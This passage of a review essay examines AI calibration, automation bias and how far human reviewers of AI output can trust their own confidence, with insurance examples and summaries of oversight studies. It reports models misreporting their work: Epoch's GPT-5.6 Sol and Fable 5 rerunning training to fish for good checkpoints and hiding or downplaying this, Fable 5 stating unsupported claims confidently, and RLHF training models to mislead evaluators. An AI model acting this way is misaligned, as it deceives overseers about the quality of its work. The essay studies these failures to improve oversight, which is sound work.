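Calibration also depends on the task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026), of the company Toryx, asked more recent models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. In one condition, the models had only the documents they needed, and in the other, those documents were buried among irrelevant ones. The table gives averages for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 over all answers with a stated confidence.

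| | Confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, needed documents only | 98% | 83% | 16 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, buried documents | 98% | 79% | 19 points |
| Fable 5, needed documents only | 92% | 89% | 2 points |
| Fable 5, buried documents | 88% | 81% | 8 points |

With only the needed documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave every answer at least 90% confidence, so its confidence gave a reviewer almost no help in deciding which answers to check. Fable 5's confidence was more useful. In the buried condition, the model gave six answers less than 60% confidence, and five of them were wrong. But its answers with 80% to 89% confidence were right only about 65% of the time in both conditions.

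These gaps are probably somewhat too large. Sánchez found that the automatic grader had rejected some right answers because of their wording, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Across all six models, 72% of the answers marked wrong in the buried condition came with at least 80% confidence, but a provisional regrading lowered that share to about 50%.

Calibration also varies between models on mathematical proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.12 or 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, but 0.27 for Gemini 3, the second-best performer on the task. A buyer who chose a model by its accuracy could easily get one whose stated confidence is misleading.

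Buyers usually can't look up how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the developers' reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All the reports gave results on many tests of ability and safety, but none gave calibration figures. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include them, and they showed that training on human feedback made calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also note that most tests give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model therefore always does at least as well by guessing, and developers who train for high scores will encourage confident guesses.

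An insurer that wants to show its assessors a model's confidence would therefore have to test the model on the insurer's own past claims, and test it again whenever the model changed.

### Reports that overstate their results

Many AI outputs contain no confidence figure. A reviewer who receives a long report without one has to judge its reliability from how it presents its findings, and the report can sound far too confident even if it contains no false numbers.

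David Owen and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI describe an example in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to invent a method for training language models that would match a recent human invention they had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and had to write up its results. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

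The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also explained the new methods at length, although the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work they built on.

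Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of such a model's research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of using it. Their evidence comes from one task with two models, so it can't show how often write-ups are misleading. Sánchez reports a smaller case. While helping prepare the paper on financial documents, Fable 5 presented accurate tables of results together with three unsupported claims about the paper's design, all in the same tone. Sánchez noticed the problem only because the claims didn't fit the experiment.

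Accurate numbers can make the text around them seem equally reliable, and checking the numbers would not have exposed the problem in either case. Epoch's researchers could compare the write-ups with the transcripts and training runs, but a reviewer who had only Sol's write-up would not have known about the reruns.

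## Automation bias when people check machine output

In most of the advice experiments so far, people answered questions with an AI's help, whereas a reviewer usually checks a finished output for errors. Psychologists began studying this kind of checking in aircraft cockpits, long before chatbots existed, and later experiments have tested teachers, doctors and people doing office tasks. The researchers rarely asked participants how sure they were of their decisions.

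### What the cockpit studies found

By the late 1990s, cockpits, intensive care units and nuclear power plants were increasingly using computers to monitor equipment and recommend actions, with the aim of reducing human error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested such a computer on a simulated flight task. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), 80 students took part, half with the computer and half with only the flight instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who had it did worse than those who didn't. Skitka and her colleagues compared error rates, so the result doesn't show whether the students with the computer also felt more confident.

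Professional pilots made similar errors when Mosier, Skitka and Heers had them fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling some pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who felt accountable anyway were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, so it may just mean that careful pilots also feel responsible.

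The same pilots tended to "remember" warning signs they would have expected to see but that never appeared. A reviewer with such a memory could honestly report that they had checked something and feel sure of the result.

In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews followed wrong instructions from the automation (commission errors) and missed problems it had not flagged (omission errors) as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, perhaps because people who know about the bias question the instructions they receive but still don't look for problems the automation hasn't flagged.

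Divided attention partly explains automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to experts as well as novices, and practice alone does not prevent it.

### Three ways to miss an error

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests one cause where there are several, and so leads organisations to choose remedies that don't work. They studied alerting systems in health care, but the point holds for an insurance office too. Take the earlier example of the invoice dated before the flood. An assessor could approve that claim for any of these reasons:

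- They did not look. They never opened the invoice.
- They looked and deferred. They noticed the date, but assumed that the AI had a good reason to accept it.
- They looked and judged wrongly. They read the date, but mistakenly believed that the policy covered earlier repairs.

The office's records would show the same wrong approval each time, but the assessor would have different amounts of evidence and so reason to feel more or less sure. The following figures come from the earlier example, in which the assessor is right on 66% of claims, the AI is right on 75%, and their mistakes are unrelated.

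| What the assessor did | Evidence for paying the claim | Justified confidence | Escalates below 75%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not look | The AI's recommendation | 75% | No |
| Looked and deferred | The AI's recommendation, against their own reading | 61% | Yes |
| Looked and judged wrongly | The AI's recommendation and their own reading | 85% | No |

An assessor who misjudges the invoice is therefore likely to be the most confident, because their own mistake seems to confirm the AI's. One who defers is likely to be the least confident, and deferring is the only one of these errors that a 75% escalation threshold would stop. The percentages are correct across all the claims handled in the same way, but they don't show that the assessor is wrong about this one.

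A more accurate AI makes the problem harder to spot. If it were right on 95% of claims, the same calculation would give 95% for an assessor who didn't look, 91% for one who deferred and 97% for one who misjudged the evidence. All three would approve the claim without escalating it.

These are predictions about people who weigh evidence sensibly, and real reviewers may not. In the first example, an assessor who falsely remembers checking the invoice would be 85% sure instead of 75%. A reviewer who defers to the AI may find an excuse for its answer and stop doubting it.

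Researchers can't tell why people missed errors just by counting the errors. They can record which documents people open, or ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. They can also give the same cases to people without AI, who will make many of the same misjudgments, but not because they deferred to an AI.

### Checking figures from company reports

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 online workers a task much like ordinary office review. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure for a particular year and category of emissions, supposedly extracted by an AI, which the person had to mark as correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors. The first three figures were either all correct or all incorrect. Only the remaining seven,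 four of which were incorrect, counted towards the results.

Half the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the others and missed more errors, as one would expect if people avoid extra work. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. This difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, attitudes and other characteristics.

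Whether the extra step did harm depends on which kind of mistake does more damage. An insurer that loses far more by paying a false claim than by delaying a valid one should worry about the missed errors, even though overall accuracy held up. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct them, so that nobody can save effort by approving a figure.

Accuracy in the high sixties is also only modestly better than rejecting every figure without reading anything, which would have been right on four out of seven, or 57%.

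People caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of errors with wrong digits and about 77% of errors in which the AI had taken a figure from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors in which the figure conflicted with the definitions shown at the bottom of every screen.

Deference may not be the main reason for that low figure. In a table about the company BlackBerry, the AI's number was right, but only 21% of participants accepted it. Recognizing that it was right required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. People who deferred to the AI would have accepted the number, so most of the others must have checked it and judged wrongly. The same lack of knowledge probably explains many of the missed errors about definitions, but Beck and colleagues couldn't confirm this because they had no group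 working without AI suggestions.

The time people took also gives little evidence that they were inattentive. They spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on right ones, and equally long on figures they judged correctly and incorrectly. But these averages could hide a mix of quick approvals and long checks. In the researchers' statistical models, people who took longer overall caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

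A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference. But among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those with a more favourable view of it missed more errors and were less accurate, even after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent.

This doesn't mean an office should hire sceptics. The study didn't assign these attitudes at random, and the sceptical participants also rejected more correct figures. Since most of the seven figures were wrong, a habit of rejecting figures helped. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, sceptics would have had few errors to catch and many correct figures to reject by mistake.

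The first three figures had no detectable effect on how people treated the later ones. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that students who got no feedback did not learn how reliable a model was.

Beck and colleagues measured corrections, accuracy and time, but not confidence, so we don't know whether the people who misread the definitions were as confident as we would expect from the example of the misjudged invoice.

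### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

People may leave an error in place because an AI made it, or just because they dislike overruling anyone. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, separated these possibilities by changing only the stated source of the error. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, and randomly attributed the mark to a colleague or an AI. The teachers then gave their own mark.

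The exercise had five parts, and a checklist told the teachers which of them the student had got right. In the "harsh" version, four parts were right, so the fair mark was 8. In the "lenient" version, only one was right, so the fair mark was 2. The mark of 5 was therefore wrong by three points in either case. Goulas and colleagues measured the distance between each teacher's mark and the fair one:

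remaining error = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

| | Colleague's label | AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Mark too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, the remaining error was 22% larger under the AI label, after adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. Teachers shown a colleague's harsh mark also left almost half of the error in place, so most of the error that remained under the AI label was not due to the label.

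When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference, but the estimate is imprecise, and its confidence interval includes an effect larger than the one for harsh marks. In a combined analysis, the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient marks, which is better evidence of an asymmetry than finding a significant effect for one and not the other.

Misjudgment probably doesn't explain the difference between the labels, since every teacher with the harsh mark had the same easy checklist. The AI label must have made some teachers check less or defer more. The experiment doesn't show which, because Goulas and colleagues recorded only the final marks.

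They tried to explain the effect with a mediation analysis. After marking the exercise, teachers rated the original grader's ability, responsibility, fairness, intentions and understanding on a scale from −5 to +5. The analysis estimates how much of the label's effect passes through each of these ratings. In its usual form, the calculation is:

indirect effect = effect of the AI label on the rating × link between the rating and the remaining error

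For harsh marks, the indirect effect through ability was 0.22 points, or 73% of the total effect, and the indirect effect through responsibility was 0.14 points, or 47%. The shares add up to more than 100% because teachers who rate a grader as competent often rate it as responsible too.

Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers let the AI's harsh mark stand because they considered the AI more competent. But they report that teachers rated the AI's ability lower than a human colleague's, for both harsh and lenient marks. If the AI label lowered the rating, the formula can give a positive result only when teachers who thought less of the grader left more of its error in place, which would be the opposite of the researchers' explanation.

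The order of the questions also weakens the analysis. Teachers rated the grader after choosing their own mark, so someone who had kept the 5 might have rated the grader highly to justify that choice. Goulas and colleagues accept that the analysis is only suggestive. This problem doesn't affect their finding about the label, because they assigned the label at random.

AI grading influenced teachers even though they were reluctant to allow it, rating their willingness at −1.03 on average on the same scale. The survey covered their views of the grader and their skill with technology, but not how sure they were of their own mark, so a teacher who left a harsh mark at 5 may have felt certain or had serious doubts.

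### Doctors with faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the physicians received the original recommendations, and the other half received a version in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six.

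About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. Those given the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the faulty set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The faulty set had errors in only half the cases, so if scores on the other half were unaffected, physicians lost an average of about 28 points on the cases with errors.

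The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it is hard to say how much of this loss was automation bias. A physician who rejected a wrong suggestion and worked alone would still do worse than one who received the right answer. In Shaw and Nave's first puzzle experiment, for instance, most of the difference in performance between right and wrong advice came from lacking good advice.

Twenty hours of training were not enough to make faulty advice harmless, but the trial doesn't show that the training was useless, since every physician had received it. The two planned outcomes were the reasoning score and whether the physician's first choice of diagnosis was right. Neither measures confidence, so the trial can't show whether physicians who accepted a false diagnosis would have asked a colleague about it.

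### Whether expertise protects reviewers

Experts should misjudge fewer cases and have less need to defer to the AI. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found some support for this in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, which compares studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations. They count nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, although their breakdown of the nine adds up to ten.

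In five of the studies that found automation bias, online workers did tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. In two others, experts did an unfamiliar task. In the remaining three, experts did something close to their real work, and the evidence of bias was much weaker. All four studies that found no automation bias also tested experts on familiar tasks.

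Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that much of the bias in this research comes from participants who have no reason to make an effort. That is plausible, but most of the studies that found bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than checking something that has already happened. A count of studies also doesn't show how large each effect was, and a study may find no bias because it had too few participants to detect it. The comparison covers only whether automation bias appeared, so it doesn't show how sure people were.

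Wrong suggestions can badly mislead radiologists reading mammograms, even though they are experts on a familiar task. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review gives figures for accuracy but not for confidence.

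| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with right suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The newest radiologists did nearly as well as the most experienced when the AI's suggestion was right, but were less than half as likely to give the right rating when it was wrong. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on cases the AI got right would miss this gap.

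Experts may also gain less from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's list of possible diagnoses improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Much of the improvement disappeared when the model's output was biased. This result, too, concerns the quality of the diagnoses, not the physicians' confidence in them.

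General education or skill with technology does not replace knowledge of the task. Among the Greek teachers, the AI label had a clear effect on those with a master's degree or doctorate and on those who rated their technological skills highly, but not on the others. The differences between groups are uncertain because some of the confidence intervals overlap.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The table covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which the picture showed enough for participants to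 check the advice.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as members of the public to switch to a wrong answer from the AI. The overall rates, 9.0% for the public and 3.9% for the cadets, are the kind often quoted, but they understate the problem because they include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could have made this mistake. When the AI was wrong, members of the public switched to its answer almost one time in five.

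Everyone gave an answer before seeing the advice, so people who switched had at least seen the picture before deferring. Deferring may have been reasonable for many members of the public. With two possible answers, 52% in the practice rounds is barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by following advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly.

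The paper suggests that military education, including training with AI, may explain the cadets' advantage, but acknowledges that it can't prove this. The public took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets took part in 2025 and all came from one selective American institution.

One result suggests that the cadets chose more carefully than the public when to defer. Kahn and colleagues described some advisers, human and AI, as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets switched their answers in 8.5% of cases with an extensively tested adviser and 4.6% with one still in testing. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%.

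Cadets and the public both reportedly rejected a correct AI answer in about 45% of rounds, but this figure probably includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, so they had no reason to switch. The public sample had 702 people, each with five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions had an AI adviser. That gives about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice, close to the researchers' total of 1,592. The researchers therefore seem to have counted people who kept an answer the AI agreed with as rejecting its advice.

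Kahn and colleagues use "high-confidence" to describe the well-tested advisers, not the people receiving the advice. They did not measure how sure people were of their identifications. A cadet who rejected wrong advice may have been certain of the aircraft's shape, or may have doubted both answers and kept their original one.

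## Confidence among people who judge model answers

Only a few experiments have asked people to judge an AI's answers and say how sure they are. Most belong to research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. These experiments are closer to a reviewer's job than most advice experiments, but the same confidence figure can mean something different in a review.

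### How review differs from taking advice

A reviewer has to judge the AI's output itself, not just use it as a clue to the answer. Suppose the insurance office's AI now writes the whole decision letter, including the amount to pay and the reasons. The assessor has to decide whether anything in the letter is wrong, and may have no other letter to compare it with. Even if forty sentences are true and only one is false, the letter needs correcting. The Greek teachers in the study by Goulas and colleagues were reviewers in this sense, because they judged a mark that someone else had given.

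Errors may also be much rarer in office work than in experiments. Sun and colleagues' models were wrong about 30% of the time, and Shaw and Nave's chatbot about half the time. An office that found errors in every third letter would probably stop using the AI, so assessors are more likely to read dozens of good letters between bad ones. Almost any letter they approve will then turn out to be fine.

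Reviewers may also be held accountable for the result. An assessor's name may be on the letter, for example, whereas participants in an experiment lose a few cents at most for following bad advice. Accountability could make reviewers more careful, though it made no clear difference to the pilots in the cockpit studies.

Finally, a second AI may advise the reviewer on the first one's work. For example, the office could have another model compare each letter with the claim file and flag possible mistakes. The assessor could then rely too much on either model. If both models tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is also weak evidence that a letter is correct.

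### What 97% confidence can hide

Suppose the AI writes 1,000 letters, and 50 of them contain an error. The assessor catches 20 of the bad letters and wrongly rejects 19 good ones.

| | Good letters | Bad letters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 931 | 30 | 961 |
| Rejected | 19 | 20 | 39 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Of the 961 approved letters, 931 (96.9%) are good, so an assessor who feels 97% sure of each approval is well calibrated, even though 60% of the errors have gone out to customers. The problem isn't visible in overall accuracy either. The assessor made the right decision on 951 letters, or 95.1%, but approving every letter unread would have scored 95%.

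Suppose the assessor believes that they catch 80% of errors when they actually catch 40%. That is a serious mistake, but it would hardly affect their confidence in any one letter. They would expect 10 of the 50 errors to get through instead of 30, so they would be about 99% sure of each approval. Anyone who measured overconfidence only on approvals would find a gap of 2 points.

The size of that gap depends on how often the AI is wrong. If r is the share of outputs that are right, c is the catch rate and f is the share of good outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects, then:

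chance that an approved output is right = r(1 − f) / [r(1 − f) + (1 − r)(1 − c)]

The assessor is the same in every row of the table, and only the AI changes. The assessor wrongly rejects 2% of good letters and catches 40% of errors, but believes they catch 80%.

| Letters with errors | Approved letters that are good | Confidence of an assessor who believes in an 80% catch rate | Overconfidence gap |
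|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.9% | 98.9% | 2 points |
| 20% | 86.7% | 95.1% | 8 points |
| 50% | 62.0% | 83.1% | 21 points |

The catch rate is therefore the better measure for oversight. Studies also need to report the share of good outputs that the reviewer rejects, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. To find out whether reviewers are overconfident about their checking, researchers would have to ask them what share of errors they think they catch, then subtract the share they actually catch.

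Confidence in single decisions is still worth recording, because if a reviewer were less confident about approving the 30 bad letters, a colleague would know which approvals to check. The experiments below mostly measured confidence in single answers, so they can show how sure people were when the AI was wrong, but not what share of errors people thought they caught.

### Questioning a model about law, surgery and Lojban

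Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed transcripts from a 2022 study in which Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. The reanalysis found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people did best when they talked to the model least. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest. That strategy raises accuracy without anyone catching an error, and it stops working once the model knows everything the person knows. The evidence is only suggestive, since people may also have had longer conversations about harder questions.

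For their own first study, Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions that few people could answer. Each of the 192 participants received four questions, each with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They stated how likely they thought each answer was to be right, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then revised their probabilities. They knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The researchers had already tested the model on these questions, and gave each participant three it had answered correctly and one it had got wrong.

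Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's original answers. The probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81.

The 6-point difference between 81% and 75% probably overstates the overconfidence gap, because the 81% comes from a statistical model that averages log-odds, which gives extra weight to extreme answers. If one person says 60% and another says 99%, the plain average is about 80%, but averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 92%. The plain average in the study was probably below 81% and may have been close to 75%. The result shows that people came to trust the model's answers a great deal, but it does not show that their overconfidence gap widened.

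On average, talking to the model made people more confident in its original answer even when that answer was wrong, though the effect was larger when it was right. The conversation multiplied the odds they gave to the answer by about 4.5 when it was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong.

Each of the study's 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them chose the right answer, a catch rate of 38%. Someone who ignored the model and tossed a coin would have been right about half the time.

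Even the 38% overstates how often careful questioning exposed the model's error. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation, so there was no error left to catch. In 12 others, participants got nothing useful from the model, already knew the answer, broke the rules or apparently gave the opposite answer to the one they meant. In the remaining 40, about one in five of all cases, they drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from the model's replies. This kind of questioning might work less well on a model that was wrong but didn't contradict itself.

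### Arguments for both answers

Before the conversation, half the participants read two short arguments by the model, one for each answer. Recchia and colleagues hoped this would make people consider that the model might be wrong.

Reading both arguments weakened people's deference to the model. The odds they gave to its original answer grew about 2.9-fold, compared with 5-fold in the other group, and they were more accurate when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the other group, but the two groups' accuracy gains over the conversation did not differ significantly.

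Yet the arguments made people's Brier scores worse, at 0.376 compared with 0.329. To see how that can happen, suppose a person always gives the same probability, p, to the answer of a model that is right 75% of the time. Their average Brier score will be:

Brier score = 0.75 × 0.25 + (p − 0.75)²

Someone who always says 80% will get a Brier score of 0.19, and someone who always says 60% will get 0.21, which is worse. But the second person is much less confident in the model's wrong answers and has more reason to look again or escalate. Because the model is usually right, people who trust it get better Brier scores, even if they then miss its errors. Recchia and colleagues explain their result in much the same way and warn that it may not hold with a less accurate model.

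Whether the two groups did better than someone who says 50% every time depends on which formula produced the reported scores. If it was the formula used so far, both groups did worse than the 0.25 that person would score. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for both possible answers, which doubles every score on a two-option question. If the reported scores use that version, both groups beat the equivalent score of 0.5. The group that read both arguments did worse than the other group under either formula.

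### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

The conversations in the first study were short, and participants had no way to check what the model told them. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers more time, better pay and access to the web. Each freelancer answered 48 questions on the same subjects over several weeks. For each question, they stated a probability before reading GPT-4's answer and explanation, again after reading them, and a final time after researching the question online for about 20 minutes without AI. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

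GPT-4 also advised half the freelancers on how to check its answer, by writing six research questions for them. For example, when its answer depended on the Lojban word for "cry", it suggested looking up the word's exact meaning.

The suggestions did not improve accuracy. People who received them were right 73% of the time, those who did not were right 74% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. In the first of two recruitment waves, the suggestions appeared to lower accuracy slightly (72% against 74%), but in the second wave the groups did not differ significantly. Experts who examined the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

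Reading GPT-4's answer made people more confident that it was right, and researching the question made them more confident still, even when the answer was wrong. This happened in both groups, and also in the second wave, when participants earned an extra $15 for each right answer.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the version published by the AAAI conference, quotes some of the participants' reasons. One participant used all the research suggestions for a medical question, found nothing that disputed GPT-4's wrong answer, and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Another still understood little of a legal question after researching it and leaned toward the AI's answer because the AI was usually right.

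Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what a person already believes. In their view, people expected GPT-4 to be right and became more confident whenever they found support for any of its claims.

Still, some increase in confidence would have been reasonable. If people look for a mistake and find none, the answer is more likely to be right. How much more likely depends on how often such a search exposes mistakes. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, research exposes 40% of its wrong answers, and research never casts doubt on a right one. By the formula for approved outputs, an answer in which research finds no mistake is right 83% of the time. Someone who thinks research would have exposed 80% of wrong answers will be 94% sure. That person is overconfident by about 10 percentage points because they overestimate their catch rate,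 even if they weigh everything they read fairly.

This explanation and confirmation bias could both be true, and we cannot use the probabilities that participants gave to tell them apart. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in a weak check should be only slightly more confident than before, whichever explanation is right.

The research also helped overall. Confidence in GPT-4's answers rose more when the answers were right than when they were wrong. Among people without the suggestions, research roughly doubled the odds they gave to the correct answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy may therefore have grown, shrunk or stayed the same, and Recchia and colleagues do not report it. Their study does show that confidence in wrong answers rose, which matters for oversight.

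### The ten people who worked without AI

Recchia and colleagues also had ten people research the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. These ten were right 73% of the time, about as often as people who saw the answers. The two best scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, and the two worst scored 50% and 58%.

This is weak evidence that GPT-4's answers were useless to people who could search the web, or that they held back the people best at research, because an average from ten people with such varied scores is imprecise. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 82%, so GPT-4's answers could have raised or lowered accuracy by several points without it showing in the comparison. The researchers also recruited these ten people separately instead of assigning them at random, so the ten may have differed from the others in skill or effort.

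Recchia and colleagues report accuracy but not confidence for this group, so the most important comparison is missing. People who research their own first guess might also become surer when it is wrong. If their confidence rises just as much, the problem is how people research hard questions, and seeing an AI's answer doesn't add to it. To test this, researchers would need to randomly assign people to start from an AI's answer, a person's answer or their own, and record their confidence before and after the research.

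### Convincing answers and insecure code

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model to produce answers people rate highly. The paper reports that this training made a model better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that human evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems.

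The evaluators' catch rates therefore fell by the same amounts, although the evaluators were no less able than before. A reviewer who knew how many of an older model's errors they caught could easily overestimate how many of a new model's errors they would catch. However, these figures measure missed errors, so they don't show that the evaluators were highly confident or that the overconfidence gap widened.

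Perry and colleagues tested an early AI coding assistant in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* People who had the assistant wrote less secure code than people who didn't, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. This is evidence that the assistant widened the gap between confidence and quality, though the study did not measure that gap in percentage points. The participants were writing programs with an AI's help, not reviewing finished ones, and programmers may be more attached to code they have worked on than reviewers would be. Today's coding models are also far more capable.

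### A second AI that checks the first

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people judging one AI's output with advice from another. Participants decided whether individual sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. To help them, the researchers built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. On 1,918 sentences that trained raters had already checked, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people working alone.

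An organisation could accept the fact-checker's confident verdicts and send the rest to people. Jain and colleagues estimated the fact-checker's confidence by running it many times on the same sentence and counting how often its verdicts agreed. On the 280 sentences where agreement was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using people for those sentences and the fact-checker for all others raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

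Jain and colleagues then tested whether the fact-checker could help people with the sentences on which it had low confidence. Separate groups of about 70 people saw different parts of its output. The table shows how often individual raters in three of the groups were right.

| What people saw | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
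| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. People who saw everything did much better than people without help when the fact-checker was right, and much worse when it was wrong. Overall, they were slightly more accurate, though the difference could be chance. Seeing only the search results and quotations helped when the fact-checker was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

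The column for wrong verdicts shows how often people overruled the second AI, the fact-checker, when it was wrong. Its mistakes could include rejecting an accurate sentence, so the column only approximates how often people caught Gemini's errors. An office that adds a second AI therefore needs to know how often its reviewers catch each model's errors.

People relied too much on the verdicts despite warnings that they could be wrong. In a further experiment, offering a bonus of an hour's pay for getting at least 80% right didn't fix the problem. In a later round, raters with more practice were right 82.7% of the time without help. The search results and quotations no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and seeing the full output with the fact-checker's confidence made them less accurate than working alone.

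Raters in these experiments stated their confidence in every judgment on a four-point scale. Those ratings could have shown whether the second AI also made people overconfident, but Jain and colleagues did not analyse them. Their results show over-reliance, but not whether raters were highly confident or whether the gap between their confidence and accuracy widened.

### Debates between AIs

One group in Jain and colleagues' study read two outputs from the fact-checker, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This is a simple form of AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. Its supporters hope that a false claim will be harder to defend than a true one. In this experiment, the debate did not mislead people when the fact-checker was wrong, but it also didn't help them when the fact-checker was right. People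 may have ignored the debate because it was twice as long as the next longest form of help.

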